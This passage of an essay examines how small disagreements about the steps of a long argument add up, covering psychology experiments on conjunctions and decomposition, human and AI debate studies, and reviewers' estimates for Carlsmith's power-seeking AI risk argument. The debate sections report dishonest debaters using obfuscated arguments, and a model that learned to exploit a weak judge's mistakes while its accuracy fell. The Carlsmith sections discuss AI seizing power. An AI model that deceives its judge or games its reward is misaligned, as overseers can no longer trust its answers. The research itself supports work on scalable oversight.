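If two people average with the same weights, the absolute gap between them on the conclusion can't exceed their largest gap on any lemma. The cautious reader of the 20-lemma argument would answer 0.95 and the confident reader 0.99, so they wouldn't discover the larger disagreement they would have if they multiplied. But if one person averages and another multiplies, they can both give every lemma 0.95 and still arrive at 0.95 and 0.36 for the conclusion. Nilsson and colleagues tested only pairs of events, so it is a guess that people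 would treat 20 lemmas this way. Beyth-Marom found in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions* that people use different strategies in different situations, all of which lead to overestimates.

How often people rate a conjunction as more likely than one of its parts also depends heavily on the events. Costello and Watts (2017) report in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* that this error is very rare for some events and happens 80 percent of the time or more for others. They argue that people follow probability theory but with random noise in their judgments. But in Nilsson and colleagues' first experiment, the students with the least consistent answers did not make the error more often, which counts against noise as the main cause.

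In *How Experimental Methods Shaped Views on Human Competence and Rationality*, Lejarraga and Hertwig (2021) analyze 604 experiments and conclude that psychologists formed a bleak view of human judgment partly because they stopped letting people learn from experience and gave them written scenarios instead. The students in Basel did learn from experience and still overestimated. But they had practiced only on single boxes and had never seen how often a pair came up, so practice with pairs might have helped more.

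### Listing the ways something could happen

Tversky and Koehler found that people judge an event to be more likely when it is unpacked into a list of the ways it could happen. Similarly, Fischhoff's participants gave a lower probability that at least one of the 12 sets of spinners would come up all black than their own answers for the separate sets implied.

Splitting up a claim can therefore raise or lower people's estimates of how likely it is. Someone who lists the steps a plan requires and multiplies their probabilities will usually get a lower number than their first impression, while someone who lists the different ways the plan could succeed and combines those probabilities will usually get a higher one. Two people with the same first impression could end up disagreeing just because they chose different lists, although neither set of experiments tested this.

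### Treating a likely step as certain

Many conclusions depend on an uncertain claim that rests on uncertain evidence. Psychologists call this kind of reasoning multistage inference. For example, someone may have to judge whether a leaked memo is genuine before using it to estimate a drug's chances of approval. *The best guess hypothesis in multistage inference* (Gettys, Kelly and Peterson, 1973) is named for the idea that people choose the most likely answer to the earlier question and then reason as if it were certain.

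Suppose approval is 90 percent likely if a memo is genuine and 10 percent likely if it is not. One reader thinks the memo is 51 percent likely to be genuine, and another thinks it is 49 percent likely. If they weigh both possibilities, they put the chance of approval at 50.8 and 49.2 percent. If each instead treats their best guess about the memo as certain, they put it at 90 and 10 percent. Their initial gap of 2 percentage points shrinks to 1.6 under the first method and grows to 80 under the second.

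The same habit would hide the disagreement in the 20-lemma argument. Both readers think each lemma is likely, so both would treat all 20 as certain and accept the conclusion. The memo example is arithmetic, not an experimental result, and it applies only when two people's credences fall on opposite sides of 0.5.

### Judging a case as a whole or in parts

Schum and Martin, in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence* (1982), had 20 students evaluate 12 invented criminal cases over five and a half weeks. Each student judged the same evidence in three ways. They gave one likelihood ratio for the whole case, showing how strongly the evidence pointed to guilt or innocence. They gave a separate ratio for each main piece of testimony, and the researchers multiplied these together. They also answered detailed questions, such as how likely a witness would be to report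 seeing the defendant at the scene if the defendant had been there, and the researchers calculated ratios from their answers.

A student's judgment of the whole case favored the same side as the product of their own separate ratios in only 132 of 240 comparisons, or 55 percent. Both methods usually favored guilt, so chance alone would have produced about this much agreement.

The students agreed most about how to rank the 12 cases when they judged each piece of testimony separately. On a scale from 0 to 1, their agreement was 0.54, compared with 0.17 when they judged each case as a whole. It fell to 0.29 when they answered the detailed questions, even though in ten of the 12 cases those questions produced the most agreement about how to rank the testimony within the case.

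Small differences that add up could explain this, but Schum and Martin did not test that. Their measure of agreement also covers only the order of the cases. The typical likelihood ratio of a case that favored guilt was 2 when students judged it as a whole, 5 when they judged each piece of testimony and 10 when they answered the detailed questions. Students could therefore agree more about the order of the cases while disagreeing more about how strong each one was.

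The experiment gives mixed support to the idea that people treat likely steps as certain. When two equally credible witnesses contradicted each other, students gave the second no weight, or even counted the second as supporting the first, in 57 of 120 judgments. In those cases, the same students' detailed answers correctly made the second witness count against the first. But students also gave testimony less weight when more steps separated it from the question of guilt, which they would have had less reason to do if they had treated every step as certain.

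### Whether building an estimate from parts makes it more accurate

Researchers have mostly tested accuracy on quantities, such as how many packs of film Americans buy, because they can look up the answers. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (1975), Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon asked some of their 151 participants to answer questions directly and gave the others the same questions split into parts. Splitting the questions made the answers more accurate, especially when people knew little about the subject.

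In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) found a more limited benefit. They collected 1,078 estimates of ten quantities from 280 people, who either answered directly or estimated parts that the researchers multiplied. The table shows six of the ten quantities. An error of 10 means that a typical answer was ten times too high or too low. The spread, which measures how much people disagreed, is the 75th-percentile answer divided by the 25th-percentile answer.

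| Quantity | Error, direct | Error, from parts | Spread, direct | Spread, from parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of the United States | 34 | 1.7 | 200 | 2.3 |
| World wheat production | 46 | 6.9 | 2,000 | 7.8 |
| US car accidents per year | 93 | 1.9 | 15 | 52 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 | 23 | 71 |
| US bank failures in a year | 10 | 20 | 42 | 55 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 47 | 10 | 138 |

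Estimating a quantity from its parts improved accuracy for five of the six quantities in the millions or more, and reduced it for three of the four smaller ones. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain on the large quantities as roughly twentyfold, but they got this figure by subtracting one error from the other. Dividing one error by the other gives a typical improvement closer to fourfold.

They conclude that splitting a problem helps when the answer is a very large number that people are unsure of and the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. The errors in the parts also should not all be in the same direction. If two parts are each estimated 20 percent too high, their product is 44 percent too high. The question about Argentine immigrants did not meet these conditions, because people disagreed as much about each part as about the answer.

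Accuracy and agreement did not always improve together. Splitting the problem reduced the spread of estimates for five of the ten quantities and increased it for the other five. People who estimated the number of car accidents directly gave fairly similar answers that were far too low, while those who split the problem came much closer to the truth but disagreed more.

These results do not apply directly to credences because credences, unlike estimates of quantities, have an upper limit of 1. The condition that errors should not tend in the same direction applies to both.

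### When the calculated answer looks wrong

People who multiply the probabilities of uncertain steps may not believe the result, and they can reasonably suspect the calculation, as those who warn of a "multiple stage fallacy" do. MacGregor and Armstrong mention an earlier experiment in which people estimated the same quantity by two different methods and then revised their estimates. The revised estimates generally fell between the original two.

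Suppose both readers of the 20-lemma argument first thought the conclusion was 60 percent likely. If each settles halfway between this impression and their calculated answer, the cautious reader moves from 0.36 to 0.48 and the confident reader from 0.82 to 0.71, which halves the gap between them. If each reader's first impression had instead matched their calculated answer, the gap would not have narrowed.

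To be consistent with their new credences in the conclusion, the cautious reader would have to raise their credence in each lemma from 0.95 to about 0.964, and the confident reader would have to lower theirs from 0.99 to about 0.983. The earlier experiment suggests that people might do this but does not establish it, because its result concerns estimates of the whole. If they do, their stated credences in the lemmas partly reflect what they already thought of the conclusion, and arguing about a single lemma may not address the source of their disagreement.

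## Experiments with debates, human and AI

Debate often helps judges choose the right answer, but some judges do worse after reading a debate. Few experiments show whether debate can settle a disagreement made up of many small differences, because most used arguments too short for small differences to add up. The main exception is a set of debates between people about physics, in which a difference of a few percentage points on a single claim could decide the outcome.

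### Physics debates between people

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI ran debates about short but tricky problems from the book *Thinking Physics*, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The debaters understood the physics and the judges did not. One debater argued honestly for the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain in *Writeup* that the goal was for judges to choose correctly more than 90 percent of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate.

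At first the debaters exchanged free text, and the results were unreliable even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on a debate. A dishonest debater could pretend not to understand a question, or steer attention away from the weak part of an argument. The team therefore introduced a structured format:

1. Both debaters support their positions with two to four short claims.
2. Each debater objects to parts of the other's argument.
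3. Each debater accepts or challenges the objections.
4. One challenged objection becomes the topic of the next round. The team let the dishonest debater choose it, to make the test harder.
5. When the debaters reach the last round or stop challenging objections, the judge decides that round. Whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

Dishonest debaters could still use vague wording and decide later what they had meant. To prevent this, the rules let a debater question an opponent's teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. If the teammate's answer conflicted with what the opponent said later, the judge could see the contradiction.

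Another problem was that many of the judges the team recruited online were careless, so Barnes and Christiano started accepting only people who answered five reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. The second condition made sure the debate problems would still be hard for them.

### How sure the judge has to be

The debaters also needed a way to express uncertainty. Suppose the honest answer is that a claim is 98 percent likely to be true, and the dishonest debater says 99.99 percent. If the debater who gave the higher probability to the actual outcome wins, the dishonest debater wins 98 percent of the time.

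Barnes and Christiano fixed this with a logarithmic scoring rule. When the claim is true, the debater who said 99.99 percent gains log(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.02. When it is false, that debater loses log(0.02/0.0001), or about 5.3. If the claim has a 98 percent chance of being true, exaggerating therefore loses about 0.09 on average.

A judge who is unsure whether the claim is true has to weigh both outcomes. If the judge's credence is j, a debater who says a beats one who says b when

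j × log(a/b) + (1 − j) × log((1 − a)/(1 − b)) > 0.

In Barnes and Christiano's honest arguments, the largest gap at the end of a branch was between roughly 100 percent and 96 percent. The table applies the formula to similar gaps. The first row uses the credences of the two readers of the 20-lemma argument.

| More confident debater | Less confident debater | Credence the judge needs to favor the more confident debater |
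|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.95 | above 0.975 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | above 0.978 |
| 0.999 | 0.96 | above 0.989 |
| 0.9999 | 0.96 | above 0.993 |

These figures are consistent with what Barnes and Christiano observed, that the judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident to favor the honest debater. Suppose the honest debater is the more confident one, and a well-informed person would give the claim a credence of 0.999. An estimate within 3 points of that would normally count as very good, especially from someone who can't solve easy physics problems, but a judge who is 3 points too cautious gives the claim 0.969 and sides with the dishonest debater in every row.

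Asking the judge about more claims doesn't help if the judge is too cautious about all of them. If a conclusion depends on 30 independent claims, an honest debater with a credence of 0.999 in each claim should have a credence of 0.97 in the conclusion. A judge with 0.969 in each should have 0.39, and a dishonest debater with 0.96 should have 0.29. The judge therefore ends up much closer to the dishonest debater.

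The judge can't solve this by always trusting the more confident side, because that would mean accepting obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither side can locate. In these arguments, it is the dishonest debater who is sure of every claim, while the honest debater doubts each one a little. If the judge always favored doubt instead, they would reject long arguments that are true.

One reader of *Debate update* noticed how little the honest debater's knowledge of physics helped in such a case. In an argument about a ball attached to a pole, the honest debater had spread doubt equally over the parts, giving the same probabilities as someone who knew only that the conclusion was false.

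Honest arguments could also fail for ordinary reasons. One argument about icebergs had more than 20 claims by the time its author had finished just one branch. The honest side would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on the ninth claim, because the author had not thought enough about which Wikipedia quotations could support that claim.

Barnes and Christiano thought they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied. But when the same reader asked whether they had tested if other experts could find the flaws in the transcripts, the answer was "Not systematically". A fresh expert might therefore have found some of the flaws.

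Barnes told the podcast host Daniel Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for the work. The team gave up large statistical comparisons early on to find and fix failures faster. The evidence therefore comes from particular arguments and does not measure how often judges agreed or were right. It shows that a long debate can come down to a few percentage points, but not how often this happens. More tests with people might not settle the question for AI, since Barnes thought AI systems might be able to use this strategy even if people are not naturally good at it.

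### A threshold for judges

Before the physics debates, Irving and Askell (2019) called in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* for experiments in which people play the AI debaters. They suggested that debate amplifies a judge's strengths and weaknesses. Good judges can follow arguments they could not have thought of themselves and correct their biases when a debater points them out, but bad judges may accept misleading evidence that fits their biases, which a debater trying to win will supply. If so, debate should work only when the judge's ability is above some threshold.

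Irving and Askell call this model "only intuition". Debate might neither clearly work nor clearly fail across a wide range of judge ability. The threshold might also vary so much between questions that even strong judges would fall below it on many.

In an earlier informal test, a small misunderstanding decided a debate about a question in theoretical computer science. The judge, a layperson, misunderstood the question and sided with the dishonest debater, and the honest debater never found out what had gone wrong. In a second debate, the researchers let the judge ask questions throughout.

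The threshold should rise with the number of steps in an argument. Suppose a conclusion depends on n independent claims all being true, and a judge gives each one a credence of c. The judge will think the conclusion is probably true only if cⁿ is above 0.5. With a credence of 0.97 in each claim, the judge accepts an argument with 20 claims (0.54) and rejects one with 30 (0.40). To accept an argument with 100 claims, the judge must give each one more than 0.993. A judge who does well in short debates may therefore be below the threshold for long ones.

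In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found something like a threshold in short debates. A strong AI model answered a programming problem or a logic puzzle, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In some cases the judge saw only the strong model's defense of its answer (consultancy). In others, a second copy of the strong model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree.

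The researchers scored the judges on a scale from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers. Adding the critic raised the score by 14 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and made no measurable difference for the other two. One of the three gains fell to 7 points with a simpler prompt. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said.

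*When does debate help a weak judge?* describes a case in which a critic changed the judge's verdict. A program had to decide whether a tree with n nodes could have subtree sizes adding up to s. It rejected only totals below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample cases and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge tested n = 3 and s = 3, which is impossible because the total must be at least 5, and rejected the program.

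In one debate that failed, the critic correctly said that a program gave the wrong answer when n was 0. The judge replied with a table that wrongly showed the program handling n = 0 separately. This judge had checked the argument for itself in 82 percent of its correct verdicts in consultancy, but in only 31 percent of those in debate.

Elasky and colleagues describe the result as a capability threshold but warn that five pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule. Their weaker judges also gained nothing overall, whereas Irving and Askell's model predicts that debate makes weak judges worse.

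*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) did find a case of this. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated obscure claims in science and technology, each making three statements of up to 100 words. After reading the debates, the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72 to 48 percent accuracy, while the much stronger GPT-5.2 rose from 85 to 90 percent and human judges rose from 41 to 58 percent.

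The human judges knew the least at the start, since about half of them held a false belief about the topic, but they gained the most of the three. So the ability that matters can't simply be knowledge of the subject, and may have more to do with how well a judge checks an argument, as Elasky and colleagues' results suggest.

### Why these debates stayed short

The studies by Elasky et al. and Carro et al. mainly measured accuracy, and neither used an argument long enough to test whether small disagreements compound. One failed test shows that a program is wrong, however many steps it has, and the judge can work through that test. In the physics debates, the honest debater facing an obfuscated argument had no such test to offer.

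Elasky and colleagues also found that debating a step does not always settle the conclusion. In early trials with olympiad mathematics, models often reached the correct final answer through nonsensical reasoning. A critic could therefore show that a step was false without showing that the answer was wrong, and the judge ruled only on the answer. A debate that narrows to one lemma is useful only if the conclusion depends on that lemma.

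In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind used mathematics problems to test whether debate still helps when models train to win it. They rewarded a model when a weaker judge accepted its solutions. Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's peak accuracy was 74.7 percent with the critic and 72.6 percent without it. Training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3 percent, but such answers would not be available for the questions debate is meant to address.

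The model learned to exploit mistakes faster with a weaker judge, but adding a round in which the model replied to the critic made up for this. So the ability a judge needs may depend partly on the number of rounds. Elasky and colleagues, in contrast, found that replies to the critic made no measurable difference. In the cases where debate helped, their judges reached the same verdict with and without the replies 94 to 99 percent of the time. They tested existing models without training them to debate, so extra rounds may matter only once models start learning to exploit the judge.

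Kenton and colleagues limited the critic's statements to 150 words. In earlier trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. They acknowledge that the limit can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle point clearly. The limit would be an even greater obstacle in a debate about 30 uncertain claims.

They also report that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, critics learned to win with spurious objections. This would be a particular danger for a long, correct argument that depends on every step, because the critic can attack whichever step the judge is most likely to reject. Even if the judge wrongly rejects only one true claim in 30, the critic can win by finding that claim.

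### Judges who begin with opposite beliefs

Two studies examined judges who started out disagreeing. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics. These judges assessed whether claims about the disease were true, using either a debate between two copies of GPT-4o or advice from a single copy that argued for a randomly assigned answer. Both formats lasted three rounds, and the judges could ask questions.

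People were right 70 percent of the time after a debate and 60 percent after hearing from a single adviser. Debate's advantage was 15 points for people with mainstream views and about 5 points for skeptics, though the skeptics' gain could have been due to chance. Debate also gave people a more realistic sense of how likely they were to be right.

| Judges' views | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
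|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% | 69.0% |

Mainstream judges and skeptics were almost equally accurate, both before and after the debates. This does not show how often they agreed, because equally accurate people can make different mistakes. If everyone had judged the same true-or-false claims and their mistakes were unrelated, a mainstream judge and a skeptic would have given the same answer about 53 percent of the time before the debates and 58 percent afterward. But if their mistakes could be related, accuracy figures like those after the debates would allow any agreement rate from 40 to 98 percent.

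Rahman and colleagues compared human judges with AI judges. GPT-4o with no special instructions agreed with the human judge 68 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 52 percent after advice from one side. This suggests that hearing both sides can bring different judges closer together, but the people and the model did not start out as opposing camps. Each debate concerned a single claim, so the experiment does not show what happens when small disagreements over several claims combine.

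Carro and colleagues came closer to measuring disagreement directly. They told some AI judges to hold a true background belief and others a false one. The judges read a debate about a related claim and then discussed it in groups of three. The table shows how often judges chose the correct answer when all three in a group were copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and did not have to reach a consensus.

| Judges | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
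|---|---|---|---|
| Given a true background belief | 91.2% | 97.1% | 84.7% |
| Given a false background belief | 10.9% | 3.9% | 15.3% |
| Gap between the groups | 80.3 points | 93.2 points | 69.4 points |

The same debate drove the two groups further apart, much as Jern and colleagues' theory of belief polarization allows. Discussion then brought them closer together, but because judges mostly moved toward the majority in their group, not because the correct answer prevailed. Judges in the minority gave up their answer more often when it was correct than when it was wrong. Accuracy stayed at about 50 percent, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed either change.

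The result may partly reflect how well a model follows an instruction to hold a belief, and it varied between models. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had been given a false belief, it chose the correct answer 20 percent of the time after reading the debates on its own, up from 4 percent. The judges also disagreed widely from the start, so the experiment shows how debate affects an existing large disagreement rather than how small disagreements grow.

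In another part of the study, people read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a related one. For example, someone might read a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s and then answer a question about an accident in 2000. If changing one belief also changed related ones, debating a single lemma could reduce disagreement over many others. People answered 58 percent of the related questions correctly, and 51 percent of the initial ones. Carro and colleagues think this suggests that the benefit of debate carries over to related claims, but the result was not significantly better than guessing.

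### Debates that use probabilities

To settle a disagreement of a few percentage points, someone has to give probabilities at least that accurate. Guan and Hou tested this skill by training small language models on prover-estimator debate, in which one side gives probabilities for the other's subclaims.

The models debated answers to questions about long reading passages. The estimator's accuracy on the subclaims stayed around 60 percent. In one example, its probabilities stayed close to 0.5 at every level, even though it had access to the passage. The other side had trouble splitting up the question, and its final subclaim was barely related to the previous one.

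The study measured how accurate the probabilities were, not whether two parties came to agree. Its debates were also shallow, because deeper ones would have required too much computing power. The estimator could barely tell true subclaims from false ones, so the results can't show what would happen to a gap of 4 points. Guan and Hou think the size of the models doesn't fully explain this failure, because the rewards also gave them too weak a signal to learn from. They recommend training the estimator to give reliable probabilities before testing it on long arguments with hidden flaws.

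## Disagreement in real multi-step estimates and arguments

Twelve people who reviewed the same argument about AI risk put the probability of its conclusion anywhere from 0.00002 percent to more than 77 percent. Small disagreements that add up explain only part of this range, because every reviewer also differed from the argument's author by at least 25 percentage points on at least one step. In another project, forecasters still disagreed widely after discussing AI risk for eight weeks, and some doubted that long arguments are very useful for predicting the future.

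### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith estimates the chance that AI systems will seize power from humanity by 2070 and ruin its long-term future. He considers systems that make plans, understand what they could gain from having power over people, and can beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or hacking. He gives each premise a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

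| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. It will become possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070 | 65% |
| 2. There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
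| 5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The six numbers multiply to about 5 percent. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that could happen even if one of the premises were false.

He published the report in April 2021, and in May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. The note doesn't include new numbers for the premises, but small increases in them could account for the change. Raising each of the first five by about a seventh, for example from 65 percent to 74 or from 40 to 46, would double the result.

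His estimate was also unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. His central estimate moved between about 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind, so even one person's estimates can differ by a factor of ten.

### The reviewers' numbers

Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, invited outside reviewers to give their own probabilities. It later funded reviews by 21 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions. The columns follow the numbering of the premises.

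| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | – | 95% | 95% for 4 to 6 together | – | – | over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
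| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous 2 | over 99% | 50% | – | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | under 0.001% |
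| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

These numbers are rough. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* told the reviewers that some of the claims were "imprecisely operationalized", so two people may have interpreted the same premise differently. The reviewers also wrote before much of the recent progress in AI, which matters most for the first premise.

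People can reach the same conclusion while disagreeing sharply about the steps. Wallace and the first anonymous reviewer both ended at about 2 percent, but they were 80 percentage points apart on premise 1 and 85 apart on premise 4. Wallace doubted that anyone would be able to build the systems by 2070. The anonymous reviewer thought it very likely that people could, but expected early accidents to prompt them to fix the problem.

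Tarsney's estimates differed from Carlsmith's by 10 to 25 points on five of the six premises, but their final estimates differed by 1.5 points. Two of those five estimates were higher than Carlsmith's and three were lower, so the differences mostly canceled. Kokotajlo's estimates were higher than Carlsmith's on all six premises, and Lifland's were higher than Carlsmith's on four and equal on two.

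The overall estimates do not always equal the product of the estimates for each premise. Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to 44 percent, but his overall estimate was 65 percent. The superforecasters' median answers multiply to 0.2 percent, a fifth of their median overall estimate. Taking medians may explain part of that difference, since the median of many people's products need not equal the product of their median answers.

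### Many moderate gaps or a few large ones

Kokotajlo and Thorstad both reach conclusions far from Carlsmith's, but in different ways. In each comparison, the table takes the probability that the person with the higher overall risk estimate gave each premise and divides it by the other person's. A number below 1 means that the person with the higher overall estimate thought that premise was less likely.

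| Premise | Kokotajlo compared with Carlsmith | Carlsmith compared with Thorstad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 400 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 80 |
| 6 | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| All six multiplied | 8.5 | 233,000 |

No single premise accounts for most of Kokotajlo's disagreement with Carlsmith. If Kokotajlo accepted Carlsmith's 40 percent for premise 5, the product of his probabilities would fall from 44 to 18 percent. If he also accepted Carlsmith's number for premise 3, it would fall to 10 percent, still almost twice Carlsmith's. On a logarithmic scale, where the premises' shares add up, those two premises account for 70 percent of the gap and the other four for 30 percent.

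Most of Thorstad's disagreement with Carlsmith comes from his doubts that safe systems would be much harder to build than dangerous ones and that humanity would permanently lose power. Accepting Carlsmith's numbers for those two premises alone would raise Thorstad's answer 32,000-fold, to 0.7 percent, and close 84 percent of the gap between them on a logarithmic scale. He would still be about seven times below Carlsmith because of the other four premises, which is roughly as far as Kokotajlo is above Carlsmith.

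Whether these disagreements grew depends on the measure. The absolute gap between Kokotajlo and Carlsmith is 55 points on premise 5 but 38 points on the product of the premises. The log-odds gap also shrinks, from 3.3 to 2.7, so only the ratio between their estimates grows. Between Thorstad and Carlsmith, the absolute gap shrinks from 60 points on premise 2 to 5 points on the conclusion, while the log-odds gap grows from 6.5 on premise 3 to 12.4 on the conclusion. Both pairs differ by at least 55 points on some premise, unlike two readers who differ by 4 points on every lemma.

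### Whether splitting the argument lowers the answer

Soares argues in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that 5 percent is much too low. He and Kokotajlo both worried that the six-premise format had pushed the answer down. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple stage fallacy and gives three reasons for it. People forget to assume that the earlier stages have already succeeded, or do not adjust enough when they try. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid assigning very high probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

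In a six-stage forecast, Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 50 percent chance of passing each stage. After Trump had passed the first four, Silver's numbers implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two. Prediction markets put that chance at 74 percent, which could mean 90 percent for one stage and about 80 percent for the other. Yudkowsky thinks such numbers would have sounded overconfident without the markets to support them.

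The comparison is somewhat unfair to Silver, because by then bettors had seen Trump win for months. But a forecaster who multiplies conditional probabilities has to imagine having seen those wins, and it is hard to be as surprised by them as if they had really happened.

In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Jeff Kaufman (2016) defends the method. Yudkowsky had called Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics would work an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman replies that his probabilities were conditional, as a footnote in his original post explained, and that he left out other ways cryonics could work because he thought them very unlikely. For example, he gives less than a 0.1 percent chance to physically reviving a frozen body, instead of scanning the brain and simulating it.

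Kaufman admits that it is hard to imagine the earlier stages succeeding and to adjust fully for that success. He also found that his first version made a mistake of the kind Yudkowsky describes. That version had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave cryonics a 75 percent chance of failing for unspecified reasons. He corrected this in a later version.

As evidence that the method works, Kaufman cites businesses that estimate how many people will complete a series of steps, such as those leading to a purchase. He says that multiplying the estimated rates for the steps works much better than guessing the overall rate. But these businesses can usually measure each step, which nobody can do for an unprecedented event. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, a former participant in a forecasting tournament recalled that the top forecasters had used staged estimates "all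 the time".

Carlsmith also discusses the fallacy, and replies that using fewer premises can hide how many things have to happen, and that a bias in one method does not show that another is better. He also rewrote the argument with three premises, giving them 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again multiply to about 5 percent. He acknowledges that this is a weak test, because he was already used to thinking in six premises and tried to keep his answers consistent.

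Soares also objected to treating catastrophe as the outcome that requires many things to happen. He thought survival was the outcome that did, and Lifland made a similar complaint. If someone gives each of six steps a 65 percent chance, the probability of catastrophe is about 8 percent if catastrophe requires all six, but about 92 percent if survival does. Two people who both assign middling probabilities to each step could therefore reach very different conclusions because they disagree about which outcome requires the long chain. They couldn't compare their estimates lemma by lemma until they agreed on a list.

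### Weighing several lines of thought

In the GiveWell essay on sequence and cluster thinking, Holden Karnofsky worries about the opposite error, that a chain of steps will tend to make an unusual project look better than it is. The people planning it may leave out a necessary condition or give one too high a probability. He and Yudkowsky can both be right, because leaving out a necessary condition makes the estimate too high, while leaving out an alternative route makes it too low.

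Karnofsky's remedy is to limit the influence of any one uncertain line of thought. He compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research to make space colonization more likely. A single calculation might favor the space charity even after large deductions for uncertainty, because the possible benefit is so large. Someone using cluster thinking would count that calculation as one point in the space charity's favor and weigh it against the vaccine charity's better organization, its greater support from experts and the stronger record of charities like it. An uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another would count for no more than an argument that it is ten times as promising.

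Karnofsky notes that successful forecasting systems generally combine several models in this way and avoid giving any one too much weight. This supports the method for the kinds of questions those systems were built to answer, such as elections, where forecasters can check the results. He also limits his claim to decisions. Someone can use cluster thinking to choose the vaccine charity without forming a view on how likely space colonization is.

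This approach can greatly reduce a disagreement over a long argument. Suppose the two readers of the 20-lemma argument treat it as one of five equally important considerations, and both think the other four point to a probability of 0.5. Their credences in the conclusion become 0.47 and 0.56, and the gap between them falls from 46 points to 9.

But people can then disagree about the weights. Suppose two people agree that a long argument supports a conclusion with probability 0.82, and that the historical record suggests 0.02. One gives the argument 60 percent of the weight and the other 10 percent. Their credences are 0.50 and 0.10, although they agree about every lemma.

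Karnofsky still prefers explicit chains for finding surprising ideas, and for discussion because they reveal people's assumptions. The disagreement between Wallace and the anonymous reviewer is visible only because both gave a separate probability for each premise.

### Ranges in place of single numbers

Bates's entry in an essay contest about AI risk used Carlsmith's structure but treated each step's probability as uncertain. Bates surveyed 42 people, 14 of whom described themselves as experts. Unlike Carlsmith, he did not ask about catastrophe by a particular date. Averaging the answers in ordinary ways gave a risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI of roughly 10 to 50 percent. Bates's own best estimate was 1.6 percent, and he concluded that the risk was more likely than not below 3 percent.

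As a smaller example, suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, and nobody knows whether the probability of each is 0.9 or 0.1. If the two values are equally likely and the steps are independent, there are eight equally likely combinations. The risk is 73 percent in one of them, about 8 percent in three, and under 1 percent in the other four. The average is 12.5 percent, but the risk is well below that in seven of the eight cases, because one low probability is enough to make the product low.

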